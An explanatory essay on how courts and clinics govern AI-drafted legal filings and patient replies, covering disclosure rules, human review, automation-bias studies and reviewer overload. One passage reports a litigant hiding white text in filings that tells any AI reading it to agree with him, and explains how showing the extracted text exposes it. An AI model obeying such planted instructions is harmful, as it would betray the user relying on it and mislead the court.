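The leading English decision is *Ayinde*, from June 2025, in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister's claim against a London council cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on research that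 someone else did with AI.

*Ayinde* also extends responsibility beyond the signer. The court called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical and effective measures to make sure their lawyers comply, and warned that future hearings would examine whether they had. ABA Opinion 512 also expects managers to set policies and provide training. The English court did not define "effective", so a firm could not tell from the judgment how many false citations its procedures may let through.

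English lawyers do not ordinarily have to disclose that they used AI. Under the judiciary's 2025 guidance for judges, lawyers have no reason to mention it if they used AI responsibly, although a judge may ask them to confirm that they checked the research. In early 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted on whether to add formal rules. It proposed no declaration for legal arguments where a named lawyer takes professional responsibility, but proposed that witness statements prepared for trial include a declaration that AI had not generated their content. The distinction makes sense because a witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, and it loses some of its value if AI supplied the words, even if every fact in it is true.

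### Should lawyers have to disclose that they used AI?

Many other courts do require disclosure. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first order on AI in court filings. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025), hundreds of state and federal judges have since issued their own orders or guidance. These vary widely. New York's committee collected examples, including one from a federal judge in northern Illinois who forbids parties to draft their memoranda with AI. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration in any litigation document that contains AI-generated content.

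Some New York judges also require disclosure despite the statewide policy. They can do so because Part 161 only encourages judges to adopt its model rule. The table compares what the lawyer would have to do when filing her brief.

| Court or judge | Must she disclose AI use? | What must she certify? |
|---|---|---|
| New York model rule | No | She reviewed the brief and it contains nothing fabricated |
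| Justice Maslow, Brooklyn | Yes, naming the tool, documents and passages | She reviewed the AI-generated material for accuracy |
| Judge Mehalchick, federal court, Pennsylvania | Yes, naming the tool and passages | A person checked the AI-written passages, including all citations |
| Judge Starr, federal court, Texas | She certifies either that AI will draft nothing or that a person will check what it drafts | The check will use printed law reports or traditional legal databases |
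| England and Wales | Not ordinarily | Nothing separate |

Disclosure gives the judge and the opponent some visible provenance. If they know which passages the software wrote, they can check those first. A certificate may also make a hurried lawyer stop and think before filing. Judge Starr's order also usefully specifies how to check, which rules out using a second chatbot to verify the first one's output.

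New York's committee objected that conflicting orders are hard to follow, and that vague or overly broad ones may discourage useful work with AI. Lebovits adds that lawyers may not know they have used AI, since vendors build it into ordinary software, and asks whether they would also have to disclose using a spell-checker. Exempting research from these rules creates another problem, because research is when the tool would miss the controlling precedent. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Judge Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, requires a certification when lawyers use generative AI to prepare or draft a filing, but not when they use it for research.

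The committee mainly argues that a lawyer who has properly reviewed her brief need not disclose how she drafted it. This assumes the review took place, but the judge wants to know whether it did. Disclosure would not show this either, because a lawyer can name the tool and mark every passage without reading any of the cases she cites. Judges will also learn less from a bare statement that AI was used as more lawyers draft with it. The committee seems right to reject a blanket disclosure requirement, though marking passages has some value when software wrote them and nobody has reworked them since.

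Part 161's policy against disclosure applies only at filing. A judge who becomes suspicious can still ask questions later, as the law firm Fox Rothschild notes in *AI in New York Litigation*. The answers will be more useful if the lawyer kept her prompts and drafts. Part 161 does not require her to, though a federal judge in San Francisco requires record-keeping for AI-drafted documents. Opponents may have difficulty obtaining such records. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York court held in June 2026 that an unrepresented party's prompts, written solely in anticipation of litigation, had conditional protection as preparation for the case.

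### Rules for judges and court staff

Judges use these tools too. Of the 112 federal judges who answered a December 2025 survey that Lebovits cites, more than 60% said they used AI in their judicial work, and 30% said they used it for legal research. Errors can reach their rulings. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* recounts how Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings.

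New York's interim policy, published with the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), binds all the state's judges and court employees. They must complete training before using generative AI, use only approved products and thoroughly review the output. An approved product is technically safe but may not suit every task. Under the policy, general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for legal research and writing, whether or not they keep data private.

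Judges may not delegate their decisions to any other person or entity. Lebovits writes, "A judge may delegate drafting, but never judgment," and compares AI with the law clerks and interns who have long written first drafts for judges. A judge has delegated judgment when the software's output replaces her own evaluation of the record and the law. The principle is sound but hard to enforce. Writing a first draft involves choosing which facts to mention and which arguments to answer, so a judge who only polishes one may have delegated more than she realises.

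An appendix to the committee's annual report recommends firmer limits. Judges should not use generative AI to investigate facts or add to the evidence. They and their staff may not rely on an AI tool to confirm that a case exists or a quotation is accurate. These are recommendations because the committee has no power to set ethical standards. The one on checking cases and quotations is more specific about method than anything in Part 161.

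Judges' use of AI also leaves better records. The court system's preferred tool, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, logs prompts and responses and retains them for audit and legal discovery. According to Lebovits, court administrators may retrieve them for compliance, disciplinary, litigation or records purposes, so judges should treat their prompts as "institutional records, not private notes". The log could show that a judge asked the software which side should win, but not whether she then read the cases herself.

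The EU's AI Act also treats judges' tools more strictly than lawyers'. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The high-risk list also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, but excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments. Separate entries cover certain tools for law enforcement, including software that evaluates the reliability of evidence. A tool sold to law firms for drafting briefs would normally fall outside the high-risk class. If a lawyer and a judge both used AI to research the same precedent, only the judge's system would have to meet the Act's human oversight requirements, and only from December 2027.

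### AI output offered as evidence

A brief contains argument, and Part 161 expressly excludes evidence. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert testimony to be reliable, including when the expert used AI. The rules are less clear when a party offers AI output without an expert. In his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Lawyers cannot cross-examine the software about its methods as they could an expert.

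Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying the standard for experts to the output itself. The party offering it would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods reliably applied to the case.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on the proposed rule, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*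 (2026).

Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system. Some argued that unbiased validation tests could show reliability just as well. The committee's revised draft applies to "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert, allows other proof in exceptional circumstances and requires the party to give its opponent reasonable notice.

The proposed rule is not close to adoption. In May 2026 the advisory committee recommended no action for the time being, and in June the Standing Committee, which oversees it, sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than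 three years.

Rule 707 would require proof that the software is reliable at the task, which the lawyer never has to provide for her brief. One justification for the difference is that jurors cannot inspect a facial recognition system, whereas the judge and the opponent can look up all nine cases. The opponent will also be eager to point out a missing precedent that hurts her client. But the opponent has no reason to mention one that would help her client, so the client depends on the lawyer or the judge to find it.

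## What makes human review meaningful?

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a law firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams, discussing the June 2026 decision, points out that the policy did not specify how much checking that tool and task needed. A more detailed policy might have helped, but only if the lawyer had been able to follow it.

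To stop a bad draft, a reviewer needs access to the source material, the competence to judge it, enough time, and the authority to reject the draft. Her judgement must be independent of the draft, and the version she approves must be the one that goes out. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* states that at least one person must have both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it. That covers most of these conditions but not the last, because a lawyer who understands a brief and has full control over it can still file the wrong version.

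Hopkins draws on a career in British policing and risk management in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. To him, the words "human review" on a risk assessment show that somebody was involved, but not what that person could see, what she was supposed to verify, or whether her approval stayed attached to the document the organisation used.

### Access to the source material

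Reviewers cannot detect some false documents just by reading them more carefully. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, which Hopkins describes, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies between the two versions, and contacted the named transcriber. Both checks relied on sources outside the AI-generated transcripts, whose official appearance was itself misleading.

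A reviewer may also need to see the input the software received. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself put tiny white text on the white background of his court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system reading the file to agree with him. The Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the matter, so the trick had no effect. But the lawyer opposing the motion to dismiss might well upload it to an AI drafting tool. If the motion contained similar hidden text, she could read every visible word and still not know why her draft conceded a point. Showing her the plain text that the software extracted from the file would expose the instruction.

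### Competence

In *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), a Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free realised that he lacked appellate experience and hired a freelance paralegal at his own expense to help draft the brief. He read and finalised the draft, but the brief he filed contained non-existent authority and invented quotations. The court referred him to the Florida Bar, according to a later Florida decision, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026).

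The lawyer did review the draft in the ordinary sense. His inexperience would have made it hard to notice a weak appellate argument, but looking up a case takes no knowledge of appeals. To see the need for that check, he had to know that a fluent brief may cite cases that do not exist, which is a different competence. Courts now expect every lawyer to know this. *Capital Standard* quotes a 2026 ruling by a federal appeals court that ignorance of the risks, if it was ever an excuse, "is certainly no longer so".

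The nurse answering the ibuprofen question needs both kinds of knowledge too. She has to know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, and that a draft can read well even if it doesn't account for the medication list.

### Time and authority

Reviewers often fail to check because they have too much else to do. In one patent case, a brief's main author presumably knew how to check citations, but he admitted that he had not checked the AI's before filing and explained that he had been caring for someone at the time (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief*).

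Organisations can create the same problem by dividing the work badly. If a careful check of a drafted reply takes 90 seconds, a nurse who receives 200 drafts in a shift needs five hours to check them all. If the clinic gives her two, she can check 80 drafts properly and skim the other 120, or spend 36 seconds on each. Either way, the clinic can truthfully state that a nurse reviewed all 200. Hopkins makes the related point that the safeguard weakens when volume rises or experienced staff leave, even though the wording in the risk register stays the same.

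A reviewer's authority can also exist in name only. A nurse may have a button marked "discard", but if she has to write the replacement herself and her manager counts the messages she clears per hour, she will press it less often than she should. The reviewer's rank also matters. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) describes a lawyer who filed a brief with invented citations and quotations, then a corrected version that still misdescribed cases, and attributed the mistake to a paralegal's review. A paralegal can confirm that a case exists, but it is much harder to tell a lawyer that the argument has no legal support, particularly this lawyer, who kept insisting to the court that the underlying propositions were accurate.

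### Independence from the draft

According to Delaware Litigation, the "corrected" Delaware brief merely removed quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions of the cited cases unchanged. Whoever revised it seems to have started from the existing argument and looked for the smallest change that would save it.

Ehrlich (2025), writing in a magazine for trial lawyers, recounts a similar failure. Nobody at the firms involved checked the citations in a brief before filing it. The special master, whom the court had appointed to help with the case, could not find two of the cited cases and emailed the lawyers. The email should have prompted them to doubt every citation, but they removed only those two and resubmitted the brief the same day with the other false citations still in it. An associate thanked the special master for catching cases that the firm had "inadvertently included".

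A draft also influences what the reviewer checks. A nurse who reads a reply about the right dose of ibuprofen will tend to ask whether the dose is right. If she had read only the patient's question, she might have asked whether this patient should take ibuprofen at all. It could help if she formed a provisional answer from the message and chart before opening the draft, then compared the two. This takes some of the time the draft was meant to save, so a clinic would probably reserve it for messages about medicines or worrying symptoms.

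### Approving one version and filing another

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal considered a lawyer's response to an order to show cause, which required him to explain why the court should not penalise him. According to Hopkins, the lawyer said he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft still reached the court. The judges do not appear to have been satisfied with his explanation, since Carlton Fields' *Florida Appeals Court Decisions Week of August 10* (2026), a law firm's index of rulings, lists attorney competence and bar referral among the decision's subjects.

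If the lawyer's own account is accurate, he had the sources, recognised the errors, and had the time and authority to fix them, which he did. If an auditor had asked whether anyone had reviewed the brief, the truthful answer would have been yes, and the auditor could even have inspected the corrected copy. The review still did not help the court, because it received the uncorrected copy.

The same thing could happen at the clinic. The nurse might delete the advice about ibuprofen and save her reply, but a colleague working from the same inbox might send the original. Or the software might rewrite the draft when a new test result arrives after she has approved the text. Hopkins wants approval tied to a specific version, so that a later change is visible and cannot replace what the reviewer checked unnoticed. Software can enforce that link. Without such software, a lawyer in a small office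 can still check the citations in the copy she is about to submit, rather than the one she remembers editing.

Fixing a document after it has gone out is a poor substitute for reviewing it beforehand. In the patent case that Bloomberg Government reports, the judge allowed the lawyers to strike the false citations from their brief but barred them from adding anything new, so they could not replace the invented authorities with real ones.

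### Why checking the text does not reveal omissions

A reviewer can satisfy all these conditions and still miss an error of omission, because a check of the text starts from what it contains. Suppose a version of the ibuprofen reply has four sentences: ibuprofen can relieve knee pain, this is the usual adult dose, take it with food, and call us if the pain lasts more than a week. The nurse compares each sentence with a reliable source and finds all four correct. The reply could still put a patient who takes warfarin in hospital, but because it does not mention warfarin, checking its sentences will not alert her to the danger.

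To find the omission, she has to work out what a safe reply to this patient must contain, which is part of writing one. She would look up the patient's other medicines, allergies, kidney function and any history of bleeding, then check whether the draft accounts for them. The lawyer would have to run her own search for controlling precedent on each issue in the brief. Williams cites a New York judge who identified "jurisdictional slippage", including failing to follow controlling appellate decisions, as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

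How much work the reviewer must redo depends on how well she can define in advance what might be missing. A short checklist covers most of the dangers in recommending a common painkiller, and the patient's chart is finite. No such list exists for a legal brief, because the relevant precedent might concern an issue that neither the lawyer nor the software raised. Even the chart has gaps, such as unrecorded supermarket aspirin, which the nurse can find out about only by asking the patient.

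Lawyers have already solved a version of this problem in technology-assisted review, where software sorts a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's emails, by whether they are relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers can read a random sample of the rejected documents, count the relevant ones and estimate what share the software missed. Courts have accepted the method for more than a decade. Williams argues that it doesn't transfer to generated text, because a brief is a single piece of writing with no set of rejected arguments to sample. That is true of any one brief, but evaluators could still give a tool 100 legal problems whose controlling cases experts have already identified and count how often it leaves one out. The result would help a lawyer judge the risk of an omission, but it wouldn't identify a case missing from her own brief.

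### Measuring whether reviewers rely on AI appropriately

Reviewers can fall short of appropriate reliance in either direction: a nurse who trusts nothing rewrites good drafts, and one who trusts everything sends bad ones. To separate these failures, researchers can have reviewers answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer, then ask for a final decision. They calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance.** Among the cases where the reviewer began wrong and the AI was right, this is the share in which she switched to the right answer.
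- **Relative self-reliance.** Among the cases where the reviewer began right and the AI was wrong, this is the share in which she held firm.

For example, a nurse might assess 200 patient messages in this way. In 130 of them, her first answer and the AI's are both right, and in ten both are wrong. In 40, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 30 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In the remaining 20, her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps her answer in eight of these, so her relative self-reliance is 40%.

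If she keeps her answer whenever the two agree, she ends up right in 168 cases, or 84%, compared with 75% on her own. The AI alone was right in 85%, so her review made the result slightly worse than no review. A clinic that looked only at her improvement would miss this. She gave up a correct answer 12 times. If she had switched only when the AI was right and she was wrong, she would have reached 95%.

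The two rates help diagnose failures of review because they account for what the reviewer knew beforehand. If a nurse would have warned the patient about an interaction with warfarin but approves a draft that omits the warning, she has deferred to the software, and more pharmacology training will not correct that. If she never knew about the interaction, she lacks competence, and the failure does not affect her relative self-reliance because she did not begin with the right answer.

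The rates are difficult to obtain in ordinary work because reviewers see the draft first, which leaves no initial answer to compare with the final one. Williams's rates are easier to use for drafts. They measure the share of correct output accepted and the share of incorrect output caught. They don't show whether a reviewer missed an error through ignorance or deference, but the second rate is enough to work out how many bad drafts get through.

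### Why a better tool may not reduce harm

Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain a serious error, and *d* the share of those faulty drafts that reviewers catch. Reviewers miss the rest of the faulty drafts, a share of 1 − *d*. The share of all drafts that go out with a serious error is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*).

"Catch" has to mean that the faulty version never leaves the building. By this measure the lawyer in *JMOR* caught nothing.

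Suppose a clinic receives 6,000 drafts in a month and 300 of them (5%) contain a serious error. Its nurses catch 200 of the faulty drafts (two thirds), and the other 100 reach patients. The vendor then improves the model, and only 120 (2%) of the next month's 6,000 drafts are faulty. Because the nurses come across fewer mistakes, they begin to trust the tool and read less carefully. They catch only 20 of the faulty drafts (one sixth), so 100 still reach patients, about 1.7% of all drafts in both months.

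| | Earlier model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Faulty drafts (*e*) | 300 (5%) | 120 (2%) |
| Caught by nurses (*d*) | 200 (two thirds) | 20 (one sixth) |
| Sent to patients, *e*(1 − *d*) | 100 (1.7%) | 100 (1.7%) |

These figures are invented, and whether vigilance really falls so far would have to be measured. The improved model makes two and a half times fewer errors, so by the formula the nurses would have to miss errors two and a half times as often to cancel the gain, which is a steep decline. If they originally caught fewer than 60% of faulty drafts, the clinic would come out ahead even if they stopped catching any. The danger is greatest where review used to work well, because the reviewers there have more vigilance to lose.

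*d* can fall even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose that 240 of the original 300 faulty drafts contained false statements and 60 had omissions, and that the nurses caught three quarters of the false statements but only a third of the omissions, for the same total of 200. If the new model removes 180 of the false statements and none of the omissions, 60 of each remain. Equally careful nurses will now catch 45 false statements and 20 omissions, or 54% of the total, down from 67%, because most of the easier errors are gone. The clinic is safer, since only 55 faulty drafts reach patients, but most of those now have omissions. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate catch rate for each type of error.

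The formula also counts every serious error equally. Williams points out that risk analysis includes the severity of a failure as well as its frequency and the likelihood that someone will catch it. A hundred replies with a slightly wrong dose are less harmful than a hundred that overlook warfarin.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

All of this takes time, and people usually buy drafting tools to save time. The more work a lawyer hands to AI, the more output she has to verify by hand, a problem known as the verification-value paradox. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting, after which an experienced employee spends fifteen minutes checking sources, correcting errors and making sure the right version goes out. The work has moved to someone else, who is probably more senior. He accepts that this may still be a sensible trade, provided the organisation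 recognises that it is making one.

The main reply is that how long checking takes depends on how easily a person can check each claim. If the AI tool saves the lawyer four hours on her brief, confirming that all nine cases exist, at about a minute each, barely reduces the saving. Reading them to see whether they support the argument might take 20 minutes each, or three hours, which leaves her about 50 minutes ahead. If she then spends two hours searching for precedents the draft missed, she would have finished sooner by writing the brief herself. The paradox therefore holds for her if the brief needs all three checks, as a court filing does.

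Software can help with some of the checking, though mostly with the part that already took little effort. Williams describes a 2026 study in which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested citation checkers on briefs with deliberately inserted errors. The checkers reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. The one that found the most errors, 83%, also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, and lawyers have to spend time on each false alarm.

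Williams lists several choices for a lawyer when checking takes a lot of work. She can decline the task, do it without AI, or verify the output in full anyway. She can check what is practical and take responsibility for the remaining risk, as many busy lawyers presumably do already. She can also divide the task and use the tool only for the parts she can verify. For the brief, she might let the software summarise the procedural history from the case file while she researches the controlling law herself. The clinic could similarly accept drafts for questions that one chart entry will answer, such as the date of a follow-up appointment, and have its nurses write advice about medicines from scratch.

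## How often do clinicians and lawyers catch the errors?

Researchers have measured how often doctors catch errors in AI output, mostly in small simulations. In the study most similar to reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of lawyers, so the evidence about them comes from court cases.

### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

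Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted response to review and edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

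According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one addressed all four errors. The ketoacidosis draft most resembles the ibuprofen reply that never mentions warfarin, because it gave generic advice about stomach viruses and left out the warning that mattered. Five physicians noticed the error in that draft.

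Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians per faulty draft edited it without correcting the error. Edits are therefore not proof of careful review.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Only one of the 20 had stopped every faulty draft, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent at least one faulty draft to a fictitious patient. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine.

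If so, catch rates could be lower in a clinic where fewer than four drafts in 18 are faulty. But doctors may read more carefully when the patient is real and they know the patient's history. The study also had only 20 doctors and one example of each error, so it is stronger evidence that doctors miss many errors than that they miss exactly two thirds.

Studies of drafting tools in actual clinics are more reassuring, because clinicians didn't use most of the drafts, so most faulty ones probably never reached a patient. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of which recorded how often clinicians used the drafts. The rates were 12% in one health system, about 20% in another, and 17.5% in a third, where it later rose to 36%. In that third system, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little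 or no editing.

However, clinicians who ignore a draft have not necessarily caught its error. Clinicians in one of these studies complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy, and a doctor can discard a draft for its gushing tone without noticing that it omits a warning. The tools in these studies ran on GPT-4. As drafts improve, clinicians will presumably use more of them, and the protection that came from ignoring them will shrink.

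The review also describes a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies posed a risk of severe harm or death. If reviewers missed two thirds of those, nearly 5% of the replies sent would carry that risk. This estimate combines two studies with different patients and different errors, so it indicates only that the problem could be large.

### Wrong advice and trained physicians

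Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

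The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians who received flawed advice chose the correct preferred diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only three of their six cases contained planted errors. If those errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the adjusted loss in the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

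The 14-point drop is relative to physicians who had error-free AI advice. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the result doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than none. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. Some accounts overstate the result, including KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a university talk, which describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians. The KAUST notice also mentions another trial in which AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points.

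Other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its starting level. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* describes a 2020 experiment in which pathologists classified liver cancers. On the hardest cases, they were right 76% of the time alone. With the software's help, they were right 95% of the time when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong.

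The liver software classified images and generated no text. The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, by Dratsch and colleagues, also concerned image classification, not text generation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

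Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and no patient's care was at stake, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for a working clinic. The technology is now dated, but the experiment is still relevant to drafted replies because expert readers deferred to a number on a scale, without any fluent text to persuade them.

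### Why the rates differ so much

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct estimate to follow a wrong software prediction in only 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from image-analysis software. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

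The 560 estimates include all those where the software was right, and so could not have misled anyone, and all those where the expert was wrong from the start. If, for example, the software was on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of the 560, the 38 mistakes would be 27% of the cases where it could have misled anyone.

In the lung cancer trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120. In 12 observations, a pathologist adopted the AI's error and became less accurate as a result. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. A hospital that wants to know whether its pathologists catch errors needs the 10% figure, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.2%.

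| Study | Reviewers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Errors missed, out of all faulty drafts | 67% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Wrong ratings, out of mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
| *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* | Pathologists | Wrong classifications, out of hard cases with a wrong prediction | 69% (24% without AI) |
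| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Right answers overturned by wrong advice, out of all assisted estimates | 7% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists | Wrong advice adopted with a loss of accuracy, out of all assisted observations | 0.2% |

The denominator explains much of the spread, but probably not all of it. Rosbach's experts had already formed their own view of each image, while Biro's physicians started from a finished draft. Re-examining an image is also a different task from noticing that a sentence is missing from a paragraph. Difficulty matters too. When the prediction was wrong, the pathologists were 65% accurate on the easier liver cases, about twice their accuracy on the hard ones.

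In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, the experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. The software made the experts' estimates more accurate overall, even though at the 25% threshold its advice corrected 29 wrong answers and overturned 38 right ones. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have missed the losses at that threshold, where the estimate affects a patient's tests. Some of those 38 answers might have changed without the software, since two weeks had passed between estimates.

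None of these studies measured how often the clinic's own nurses catch errors. Biro comes closest, and a clinic without its own measurements would be unwise to assume that its reviewers catch much more than a third of errors.

### What court records show about lawyers

No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors lawyers catch in AI-drafted briefs. Williams describes a study that used briefs with planted errors, but it tested citation-checking software. Court records document what happened when lawyers' review failed.

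In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers could not find several of them. When the judge demanded copies, the two lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also invented, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. A similar failure occurred in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, even though the firm had a verification policy. Even Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the leading firms on Wall Street, had to apologise to a court in 2026 for a filing that contained AI hallucinations.

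The doctors in Biro's study read the drafts and missed the errors, whereas the lawyers in *Mata* and *Withers* skipped a check that would almost certainly have worked, because a search of a legal database shows within a minute that a case does not exist. Whether a lawyer catches an invented case therefore depends mostly on whether she looks it up. Catching a misdescribed ruling or a missing precedent also depends on how well she reads and searches, and these cases provide very little evidence about that.

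Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database that now lists more than a thousand court decisions from around the world dealing with AI hallucinations in filings. Nobody can calculate an error rate or a catch rate from this count, because errors that lawyers correct before filing don't appear in court records. Suppose lawyers let 1,000 filings with invented cases through. Their catch rate would be 90% if they had caught the inventions in another 9,000 drafts, but 20% if they had caught them in only 250.

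The count of failures is incomplete too. A filing enters the database only if someone noticed the problem and a judge wrote about it, so the database overrepresents invented cases relative to subtler errors and includes almost no omitted precedents. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, and these are not evidence about lawyers' review. The total can also rise while lawyers become more careful, if more of them use AI or if judges and opponents check more citations. The entries do show that invented cases still reach courts more than three years after *Mata*.

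### Does a duty to review give false comfort?

Some critics conclude that compulsory human review can do harm, because it lets an institution claim a safeguard it does not have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the argument a simple form. Let *V* be the number of documents that need review in a given period, *L* the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* the reviewers' available time. Proper review of everything is possible only if

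*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Once *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip or skim documents, and the catch rate *d* falls. Reviewers catch *Ved* serious errors and miss *Ve*(1 − *d*). Naito points out that institutions see and respond only to the errors they catch.

Suppose the clinic whose nurses stopped 200 of 300 faulty drafts a month doubles its volume without adding staff, and the nurses' catch rate halves to one third. They would still stop 200 faulty drafts a month, now out of 600, so a manager who tracks the number of corrected errors would see no change. But the number of faulty drafts reaching patients would rise from 100 to 400.

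Research on patent examiners that Naito cites provides some evidence for the mechanism. When promotion reduced the hours examiners were allotted for each application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid. The argument as a whole is theoretical, and Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis.

Naito's argument applies best where anyone can submit documents, as in courts. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito excludes diagnosis by a hospital's fixed staff, arguing that the hospital controls its caseload. Patient messages fall in between, because a clinic can limit how many patients it takes but not how often they write. Hu and colleagues report that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high.

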